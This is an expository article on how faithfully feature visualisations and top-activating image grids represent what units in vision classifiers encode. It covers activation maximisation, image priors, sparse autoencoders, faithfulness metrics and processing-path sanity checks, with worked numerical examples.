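# How faithfully feature visualisations and image grids show what vision models encode

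## What are these explanations, and what would make one faithful?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that researchers optimise until it strongly excites one chosen part of a vision model. An image grid is a small set of dataset images, often 9 to 25, that researchers show together to explain such a part. They usually choose the top-activating images, the ones that excite the part most. Both are used in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A trained network is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and a picture gives a person something to recognise in it, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. It is harder to establish whether the person has then learned something true about the network.

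### Units and activations

Much of this research deals with image classifiers, which take in the pixels of an image and output a score for each category on a fixed list. A common training set is ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Layers of neurons lie between the pixels and the scores. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by fixed weights and adds up the products. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image.

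Training adjusts the weights until the final scores are mostly right. As Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Curve Detectors* (2020), it doesn't explicitly reward a neuron halfway through the network for tracking something a person could name. Some neurons do so anyway, and the best documented are the curve detectors, a family of neurons the paper studies in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014.

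A unit is whichever part of the network a researcher sets out to explain. It may be a single neuron, which computes one number at one position in the image. It may be a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position, so a channel for fur responds to fur anywhere in the image. It can also be a direction, which is a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer. The activations of a layer with n neurons are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space, and a direction's activation is how far that point lies along it.

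Directions matter because a network need not represent one meaningful thing per neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

### One picture of each kind

The same article has a good example of a feature visualisation. To make one, researchers start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjust the pixels accordingly and repeat. They usually add an image prior, which is any constraint that favours natural-looking results. For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, this produces something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. When the researchers optimised several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges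 that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit broadly fit this pattern, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379, in layer 3b of the same network, show clocks, and someone who saw only an image grid of these could reasonably call it a clock detector. But clocks excite the unit because their rims are curves. Cammarata and colleagues traced which parts of the photographs had raised the activation, and they also tested the unit on plain curves drawn on a computer. The drawings alone drove it up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset.

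### Polysemantic units

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars might share and concluded that there is none, because the visualisations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets. Such a neuron is hard to picture and even harder to reason about. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons and so has to spread them over shared ones.

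### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the meaningful directions exist but someone has to find them. Dictionary learning is the family of methods for doing this. It rewrites the activation vector h of a layer as a weighted sum of learned concept directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, which together make up the dictionary, and each weight z is the activation of one concept for a given image. There are usually more directions than neurons, and for any one image nearly all the weights are zero. A photograph of a dog on a lawn might get a large weight on a direction for fur, a smaller one on a direction for grass, and zero on thousands of others. A "concept" here means a direction, or a group of images, that an analysis method extracts from a model and presents as one meaningful thing, though the method can be wrong about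 that.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to do this rewriting. Its encoder computes the weights from the activations, z = σ(E(h − b)), where E is a matrix, b is a constant vector and σ is a simple non-linear function. Its decoder adds up the weighted directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training moves ĥ towards h while limiting the number of concepts in use, either by penalising the total size of the weights or by allowing only k of them to be non-zero. SAEs first became popular for language models. Researchers have since applied them to vision models to recover object parts and textures, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) recounts.

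### Faithful, interpretable, convincing

An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They wrote about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to pictures. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

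They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. An alternative is to have people predict what the model does and count how often they succeed. In the two-image prediction test for pictures of units, someone sees an explanation and then picks which of two new images activates the unit more.

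Explanations also differ in how easy they are to understand, and this often conflicts with faithfulness. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) observes that the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself, but a person would learn little from looking at its weights. Any explanation that a person can understand leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, where an explanation should be faithful enough to be useful for a given model and range of inputs.

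### From model to concept

The concept extracted from a model may misrepresent the model (the extraction gap), and the picture may separately misrepresent the concept (the display gap).

A single neuron has no extraction gap in the narrow sense, because it is part of the network. But accurate pictures of every neuron can still miss features that the network spreads across several neurons. The curve detectors known in InceptionV1 by 2020 covered most orientations but not all. Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors at missing orientations that were not visible in any single neuron.

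SAEs have their own extraction gap. The weighted sum above is a hypothesis about how networks store information, called the linear representation hypothesis, and a network need not conform to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that if two things always occur together in the training images, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart. More data of the same kind would not remove this limit. For example, if every beak in the dataset came with feathers, an SAE might extract one concept where the model has two.

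Kumar and Ahuja measured how wide the gap is. They call an explanation completely faithful if some calculation that uses only the explanation, which they name a surrogate, reproduces the model's output for every input. Much then depends on which surrogate one allows. Theirs is deliberately plain. For each category i it multiplies the activation of each concept by that concept's stated importance α for the category and adds up the results:

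ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁z₁ + αᵢ₂z₂ + … + αᵢₖzₖ

This has the same form as the last layer of a classifier. They turn the resulting scores into probabilities and compare these with the model's own. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences over all categories, so 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 means they do not overlap at all.

The measure was first tested on explanations of known quality. With the model's own last-layer weights as the explanation, the error was 0. Keeping those directions but drawing their importances at random raised it to 0.862. An older measure, from the developers of the concept method ICE, gave this half-random explanation a perfect score because it did not use the importances. Checking whether the surrogate and the model ranked the same category first also largely missed the problem, since they agreed on 97.5% of images even with random importances.

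They then tested seven published methods on a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, adapted to photographs in 101 categories. Each method could use five concepts per category. The SAE had the lowest error, 0.195, meaning that on average about a fifth of the probability would have to move to other categories to match the model. CRAFT, which builds concepts from image patches of one category at a time, agreed with the model's top answer for 90.6% of images but had an error of 0.878. On a model that estimates age from face photographs, the SAE's surrogate missed the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

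That verdict is a little harsh on SAEs. Kumar and Ahuja trained one with 505 concepts on a layer that outputs 2,048 numbers, whereas SAEs normally have more concepts than the layer has neurons. They also chose to require a plain weighted sum. Someone who only wants to know whether the concepts preserve the information in a layer could reconstruct the activations from them, run the rest of the model as usual, and perhaps get a better score. Kumar and Ahuja argue, reasonably, that the surrogate stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the output, and nobody reconstructs activations in their head. More concepts would not help every method, since four of the seven barely improved, or got worse, as the number grew. The larger limitation is that the measure works only at the final layer. Curve detectors and the dog-fur unit are in much earlier layers, where the path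 from concept to output is no longer a simple sum.

### From concept to picture

None of these numbers depends on the images. A set of concepts could reproduce a model's outputs perfectly even if the images chosen to show those concepts misled everyone who saw them.

*ConceptScope* (2025), a method for finding biases in image datasets, is a fair example of common practice. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a vision model, collects the images that activate each concept most, looks for what they have in common, and has a language model write a short description. The description therefore depends on which images rank highest. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls the evidence from such images correlational. It instead gives the vision model a blank white image, artificially activates one concept inside the model, and has an attached language model describe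 what it receives. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a concept may have no influence on what the model does next, even if its top images all plainly show the same thing.

### Three claims a reader may draw from a picture

A picture of a unit comes without a stated conclusion, so the reader supplies one. It is usually one of these, in rising order of strength:

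1. Excitation: this input gives the unit a high activation.
2. Ordinary response: in ordinary images, this is what the unit responds to.
3. Exclusivity: the unit responds to this and to nothing else.

One run of the model is enough to check whether an image excites a unit. A feature visualisation passes this check by construction. It also has an advantage over a photograph, because the optimisation put everything in the picture there to raise the activation. This is the causal link that Olah and colleagues see in the method. The activation for a photograph can be measured just as exactly, but it is a response to the whole image, so a photograph of a clock can't show whether the unit responds to the clock or to its curve.

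To support a claim about how a unit ordinarily responds, a researcher needs ordinary images from the whole range of activations, including the weak ones, and a way to separate the supposed cause from whatever tends to accompany it. Cammarata and colleagues had both for their curve unit. One of them labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated. Strong activations went with curves very reliably, but they are very rare. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and then mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit. Tracing the activations back gave this some support by revealing faint curves that the labeller had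 missed, though a sceptic could still call the other 45% unexplained. The causal evidence comes from drawn curves, whose orientation, radius and colour the researchers could vary one at a time.

Exclusivity, the claim that a unit responds to only one kind of stimulus, covers images nobody has tried, so no finite sample can prove it. Researchers can search hard for a counterexample, and a single one would refute the claim. One way is to optimise a batch of pictures that must differ from each other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion study of units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, uses this method. That contrast appeared in every picture, which the researchers took as good evidence against a second stimulus. Another way is to read the weights that feed the unit. Olah and colleagues report that they set such weights by hand, following their own account of how curve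 detection works, and got units that behave much like the originals.

Even so, they conclude only that if stimuli other than curves excite the curve detectors, those stimuli are rare or have weaker effects. That conclusion required seven lines of evidence for one of the simplest families of units in the network, and they concede that several of the same checks become a lot of work for a unit such as a dog-head detector.

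## How is a feature visualisation made, and how much of it comes from the method?

A feature visualisation is the result of a search through possible images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced this search as activation maximisation. Later methods have mostly kept the basic search and changed the rules about which images it may produce. With hardly any rules, the search produces noise on a modern network.

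### Activation maximisation

Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for an image x. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Erhan and colleagues look for

x* = arg max a(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

In words, x* is the image with the highest activation among all images of length ρ, where the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without some limit of this kind, the search could often keep raising the activation just by making the same pattern stronger. Their procedure goes as follows:

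1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which lists how fast the activation would change with each pixel.
3. Move the image a little in that direction: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Suppose a unit receives only two pixels, its activation is a = 3x₁ − x₂, and images are restricted to length 1. The activation rises when the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker. If the search starts at (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 1.0. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.9, 0.7), which is rescaled to (0.79, 0.61). The activation is now 1.75. After another step it is 2.29, and the search settles at about (0.95, −0.32), where the activation is 3.16 and the negative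 value means darker than mid-grey. The two pixels have the same proportions as the weights, 3 to −1. Erhan and colleagues point out that this match holds for every unit in the first layer, so the visualisation of a first-layer unit is a picture of its weights.

For deeper units, the search is not guaranteed to find the image that activates the unit most. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the search can stop at a local peak, an image that activates the unit more than similar images do but perhaps less than a very different one would.

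Someone also has to decide what a(x) is. To visualise a whole category, a researcher can maximise the network's score for it, zᵢ, or the probability that the network computes from all the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probability of "ladybird" can rise because the ladybird score went up or because the other scores went down. In the second case the picture may have little to do with ladybirds. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the score rather than the probability in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 Distill article, also reports that maximising scores gives better-looking images, though it notes that another reason may be that the probability is harder to optimise.

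### Why the unconstrained result is noise

Activation maximisation without further constraints on an image classifier produces an image that activates the unit strongly but is full of fine patterns that look meaningless. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. A long enough search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the fine patterns still dominate.

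Part of the cause is how the gradient passes back through the network. Many layers have a stride, meaning that their filters move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice, while pixels 4 and 6 are covered only once. The pixels covered twice therefore tend to get larger gradients than their neighbours, and each step of the search adds this alternation to the image. In two dimensions, the alternation forms a checkerboard. Pooling layers that pass on only the largest value in each small area have a similar effect, because the gradient returns only to the position that held that value.

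The large number of pixels makes this problem worse. A typical classifier takes in 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A tiny change to one value has almost no effect, but the search can change all of them at once, each in whichever direction helps, and the effects add up. The objective doesn't reward changing neighbouring pixels together. Adversarial examples are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. They exploit the same sensitivity, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that a very similar search can produce them.

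More recent work suggests that much of the noise comes from the gradient itself. When a neuron's total input is negative, its output is set to zero, and the gradient drops that neuron's contribution completely. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) replaced the gradient with a softened version that keeps part of this contribution, and left the network's own computation unchanged. Ten steps along the ordinary gradient added mostly noise to real photographs, while ten steps along the softened version added recognisable parts of the target category, such as the neck and beak of an ostrich in photographs that contained no ostrich. They used no explicit image prior, but the photographs already supplied a lot of natural structure, and softening the gradient also favours some patterns over others.

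### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

An image prior removes the noise by changing which image wins. One of the simplest is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation. The search then maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how rough the image is and λ sets how much roughness counts. Blurring the image at every step has much the same effect, since it amounts to a penalty that is heavier for finer detail.

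In the two-pixel case, if smoothness forces the pixels to be equal, the best image of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. This image has lost the contrast that the unit responds to, and would suggest that the unit responds to brightness. A milder penalty can also mislead. With R = (x₁ − x₂)² and λ = 1, the best image is about (0.97, 0.26), with an activation of 2.64. The second pixel is now lighter than mid-grey, although making it lighter lowers the activation. The same thing happens to edges in real images. According to *Feature Visualization*, smoothness penalties discourage genuine edges along with the noise, and a bilateral filter, a type of blur that spares strong edges, helps only slightly.

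Another approach is to shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search has to raise the unit's activation on the altered version. Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions then gain little on average. For example, a one-pixel checkerboard inverts when it moves by one pixel, while an eye still looks like an eye. The Distill article used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and then a second shift of up to 8 pixels. This assumes that whatever the unit responds to survives such changes. That seems safe for eyes and wheels, but if a unit depends on very fine detail, the transformations could remove that detail from the visualisation.

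### Searching over waves instead of pixels

An image can also be written as a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts these waves, and the inverse Fourier transform turns them back into pixels. *Feature Visualization* rescales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. It also separates the colours using correlations measured in the training set.

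This changes the route of the search but, unlike a smoothness penalty, not which image has the highest activation. Where there are many local peaks, the route determines which one the search reaches. The Distill article leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The technique reduced fine patterns when all the other priors were off, which suggests that it does some of both.

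MACO, a 2023 method by Fel and colleagues, is stricter. As Zhu and Cangelosi describe it, MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of natural images, so the search can change only the phases. This keeps the fine waves as strong as they are in an average photograph, so they can't dominate the picture. But even the picture for a unit that responds to plain, smooth areas will contain that much fine detail.

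VITAL (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) constrains the generated picture by pushing its activations in the network's layers towards the statistics that real images produce there. This makes it harder for a picture to excite the target unit while the rest of the network is in a very unusual state, but the result depends partly on which real images the statistics come from.

### Learned image models

The strongest priors come from a second network trained on real images. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator network G, which turns a short list of numbers c into an image. The search changes c to maximise the activation a(G(c)), so it considers only images that G can make. *Feature Visualization* described learned priors as giving the most photorealistic results, but noted that it may be unclear which network a given detail came from.

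Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, discusses Gabriel Goh's use of Nguyen's technique on a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography. The images scored as least pornographic were hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the classifier had most likely seen such scenery in training as examples of harmless images. He may well be right, but a generator trained on photographs can also produce landscapes easily, so we can't tell from the pictures alone whether the scenery came from the classifier or the generator.

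Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, usually guided by text. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for text that produces images that activate a chosen category in a classifier. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the method adjusts the language model's input based on the classifier's response. They tested the sentences on 30 ImageNet categories, generating 100 images for each and scoring how well the images activated the category.

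| Text given to the diffusion model | Categories tested on features of the object itself | Categories tested on incidental features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| DEXTER's optimised text | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

For features of the object itself, the search did almost no better than prompting the diffusion model with the category's name. The diffusion model could already generate the object, so a good picture of it is weak evidence about the classifier. The search helped with other features the classifier relies on, such as a background that often accompanies the object. The scores varied widely between categories, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

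Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to calculate how natural a picture can remain at a given level of activation. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images. They look for a second distribution, q, whose images reach a chosen average activation while q stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

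q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where a higher target activation requires a larger β, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of natural images give a unit an activation of 5 and the rest give it 0. With β = 1, the 1% get a weight of 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48 and the rest get 0.99, so about 60% of the images drawn from q excite the unit. Among those, common kinds of image stay more common than rare ones. In practice a diffusion model stands in for p, and their method, EnergyDPS, adds a push towards higher activation at each of its steps.

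Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). An older prior such as a roughness penalty therefore treats exp(−λR(x)) as if it described natural images. This would make a blank image the most natural one, since it has no roughness.

### Different pictures with the same activation

A unit's activation can leave most of a picture's content to be determined by other parts of the method, such as a text used to guide the search. Zhou and colleagues made four pictures for one concept from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, while also steering the search with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The concept's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 across the four pictures, but their content changed completely as the text score rose from 4.2 to 40.8.

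Searching in colour instead of greyscale can visibly change a feature visualisation. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts human brain activity from video. They searched for still images that would raise the predicted activity of one brain region at a time. The search works the same way as it does for an image classifier. For a region that responds to faces, predicted activity reached 0.339 with a greyscale search and 0.343 with a colour search. The colour picture had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face, which they attribute to the colour search having three times as many values to adjust.

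Still, the pictures depend partly on the network. Zhu and Cangelosi applied one procedure to four classifiers. For the ladybird category, all four gave red and black spots, but MobileNet, a small network, produced clusters of repeated ladybirds, whereas ViT-B/16, which has a very different architecture, gave a diffuse picture without clear outlines. Since the procedure was the same each time, those differences must come from the networks, or at least from how the procedure interacts with them.

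### What scores of image quality measure

Researchers often support their pictures with automatic scores of image quality. Carnemolla and colleagues report a CLIP-IQA score of 0.94 for DEXTER, against 0.89 for DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion-based method. Such scores depend only on the picture, so a sharp photograph unrelated to the unit would also score well.

Comparing quality at equal activation makes more sense, and Zhou and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen concepts in DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They tuned each method until the activations were similar, then scored quality with QualiCLIP and NRQM. They also showed four human and two AI raters a set of four pictures for each concept, without naming the method, and asked them to rate from 1 to 4 how clear the shared meaning was.

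| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS does best on every measure, although its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The two quality scores rank the other methods differently, and the human raters saw hardly any difference between them. The raters' question is more relevant than the quality scores, because a set of pictures has to convey a common idea before anyone can use it. That idea can be clear but wrong, so the two-image prediction test measures something separate. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

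### What changes between restarts

The search starts from random noise, so running it again can give a different picture. Erhan and colleagues ran it nine times per unit on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most runs gave roughly the same pattern with a similar activation. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the runs no longer converged on one best image. They suspected that the method had worked because the smaller images were simple, and doubted that a simple picture of a deep unit would exist for much larger images.

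Bladon and Bent ran five searches for each of seven brain regions. The five pictures for a region showed the same kind of content in different layouts. For the face region, all five contained facial features such as eyes, noses or jaws. Even runs that started from identical noise diverged because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. So a viewer shouldn't read much into where the eyes sit in such a picture, or how many there are. Bladon and Bent did not attempt formal statistics with only five runs per region.

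Agreement between restarts is limited evidence, because all the runs share the same prior. If a generator tends to make faces, it will make them from every starting point. Finding out what the prior contributes requires changing it. For this reason, Bladon and Bent used no learned image model, only a mild penalty on the strength of the waves and a coarse 64 × 64 grid. The facial features in their pictures therefore can't have come from a generator's tendency to make faces.

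They also found that the picture with the highest activation was not always the clearest. They acknowledge replacing one of the five face pictures in their main figure with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. They recommend choosing representative pictures by eye rather than by activation.

### The dispute over tuning for legibility

That advice is sensible for someone who wants a readable picture, but it also selects for pictures that people can recognise. Researchers make much the same selection when they design the methods. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new priors because earlier versions of the technique had produced less recognisable images. Bladon and Bent set their penalty to the smallest value that visibly suppressed fine texture.

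An essay from the Explainable Intelligent Systems project, also titled *Feature Visualization*, bases an objection on this. It describes an inner loop, in which the computer changes pixels to raise the activation, and an outer loop, in which researchers change the method and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares the outer loop to a psychologist trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. If researchers kept only the methods that gave intelligible pictures, the pictures' intelligibility is poor evidence that the units are intelligible. Offert had argued in 2017 that the choice of prior is already an interpretation, made before the viewer starts to interpret the picture. The essay doesn't reject the technique, but treats the pictures as exploratory work that brings out the most intelligible side of what a unit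 does.

The Distill article contains the reply that the removed patterns activate neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". If so, leaving them out brings the picture closer to how the unit behaves in ordinary use. The essay answers that nobody has conclusively shown this. Zhu and Cangelosi give a further reason for doubt, citing earlier findings that networks classify new images correctly partly by using fine patterns that people may not recognise. If those patterns are present in photographs, a prior that removes them removes something the unit responds to.

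The reply is most convincing for the checkerboards, because the layout of strides and pooling can explain them regardless of what the unit detects. It is much weaker for fine texture and edges, which are common in photographs. The contrast that smoothness removed in the two-pixel example is also an ordinary visual pattern. Even if every removed pattern were unnatural, the outer loop could still select one natural-looking picture over another because it matched the researcher's expectations.

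Fixing the settings in advance would help with this last problem, as would making pictures of the same unit under several priors and trusting only what the pictures share. Pictures that are hard to interpret are also worth keeping. For a brain region known to respond to scenes and buildings, Bladon and Bent got parallel straight lines in all five runs, and declined to call them architecture. A generator might well have turned the same lines into a convincing row of windows, and a viewer couldn't have told that the generator had added them.

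## Does a unit's strongest input reveal how it treats ordinary images?

A feature visualisation shows only the input that excites a unit most, even if the method used to make it added nothing to the picture. Nearly all the images that a network processes excite the unit moderately, weakly or not at all. A viewer who uses the picture to infer how the unit treats those images has to assume that it treats them as weaker versions of the same thing.

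A unit's strongest input can be very different from ordinary images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural images did. They then stopped the search for synthetic images once the activation matched that of natural images. The resulting pictures looked no more natural. They had much less colour contrast than normal feature visualisations and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

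In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured whether a network processes feature visualisations as it processes photographs. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's strongest input.

### The processing-path sanity check

Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiment on InceptionV1, using units in its last layer because each one stands for a known category. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those earlier units too.

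For each layer, they took the activations that two images produced and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1. They compared three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same category, with correlation r_same
- two photographs of different categories, with correlation r_diff
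- a photograph and a feature visualisation of the same category, with correlation r_vis

They then rescaled the last value so that the other two became 1 and 0:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two photographs of cats correlate at 0.30, those for a cat and an aeroplane at 0.20, and those for a cat and a visualisation of the "cat" unit at 0.21. The score is 0.1, so the visualisation is barely closer to cats than an aeroplane is.

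InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest produces 802,816 activations per image. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that a full comparison on ImageNet's validation photographs would take about 1,800 years. They therefore drew ten categories at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared only a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs the network misclassified.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored near 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats had no more in common with visualisations of the "cat" unit than with photographs of flowers or pizzas. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns, but argue that it should match them in layers that respond to parts of objects.

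The scores rose in the last third of the network. Some of that rise follows from how the pictures were made, since raising the "cat" unit's activation requires activating the units that feed it. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can arise through different paths. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

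### How much the low scores prove

An anonymous reviewer raised the possibility that visualisations score badly simply because any unusual image would, so Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same category in both sets were still more alike inside the network than ImageNet photographs were to their matching visualisations.

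Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result. But NINCO consists of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Even if they are, images so unlike photographs would be a doubtful guide to how a unit treats photographs.

A more serious weakness of the correlation is that it gives equal weight to every activation in a layer, including those that don't affect the unit under study. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) traced a neuron that detects ears in the classifier ResNet-50 back to two earlier channels. One was active on the ears and the other on the background, but only the ears contributed to the neuron's activation. Similarly, a visualisation of the "cat" unit could get a lower similarity score because it lacks the sofa and carpet that often appear with cats, even if they don't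 affect the unit.

The zero point also needs careful interpretation, because even photographs of a cat and an aeroplane share lighting, smooth surfaces and other properties of photographs. A visualisation may lack these properties. It could then activate some of the right cat-related units but lose as much similarity by not looking like a photograph, and so score near 0. The low scores therefore show that the network processes the whole picture differently from a photograph, but not that the "cat" unit responds to different things in it. Weighting each activation by its effect on the unit would come closer to showing that.

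In some layers, small changes in r_vis can move the score a lot because the two baselines that set its scale are close together. Geirhos and colleagues left out a layer only if its baselines differed by less than 0.01. If the baselines differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in r_vis moves the score by half the scale. The choice of Spearman's correlation matters less, since two other similarity measures gave the same overall result. The experiment covered one network and one visualisation method, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might behave differently.

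### Passing the check is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass alone. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would excite this unit and pass the check, because the network would process it much as it processes photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Top-activating images pass automatically because they are photographs, yet they can mislead in the same way. Clocks excite unit 379 in InceptionV1, so a viewer could conclude that it detects clocks when it responds to curves.

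At least one newer method does pass. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) stands for the activations in a chosen layer. The second term keeps the picture's activations in that layer close to the photograph's. Using Pearson's correlation, which compares the activations themselves instead of their ranks, the paper confirms that ordinary feature visualisations do badly on InceptionV1. Its own pictures correlated with photographs of the category more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another.

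The paper calls such pictures "supernatural images", but their scores may have a mundane explanation. Suppose that half the variation in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern common to all cats and half from the individual photograph. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, while the common pattern correlates with each of them at 0.71. Exaggerating a photograph's cat-like features could move its activations towards the common pattern.

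The method also does well partly because it rewards nearly the same thing that the check measures. With λ = 0, the pictures moved away from natural images and behaved more like ordinary feature visualisations. They matched photographs very well in the early layers when λ was too high, but less well in the later ones.

A visualisation that stays close to a photograph can also mislead. In one example, the method started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the categories that the photograph had suppressed most, which gave the iguana features of a school bus. *Feature Accentuation* warns that a viewer might think the model had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. It therefore adds a mask that shows changes only in areas where the photograph already affected the unit, according to a separate calculation.

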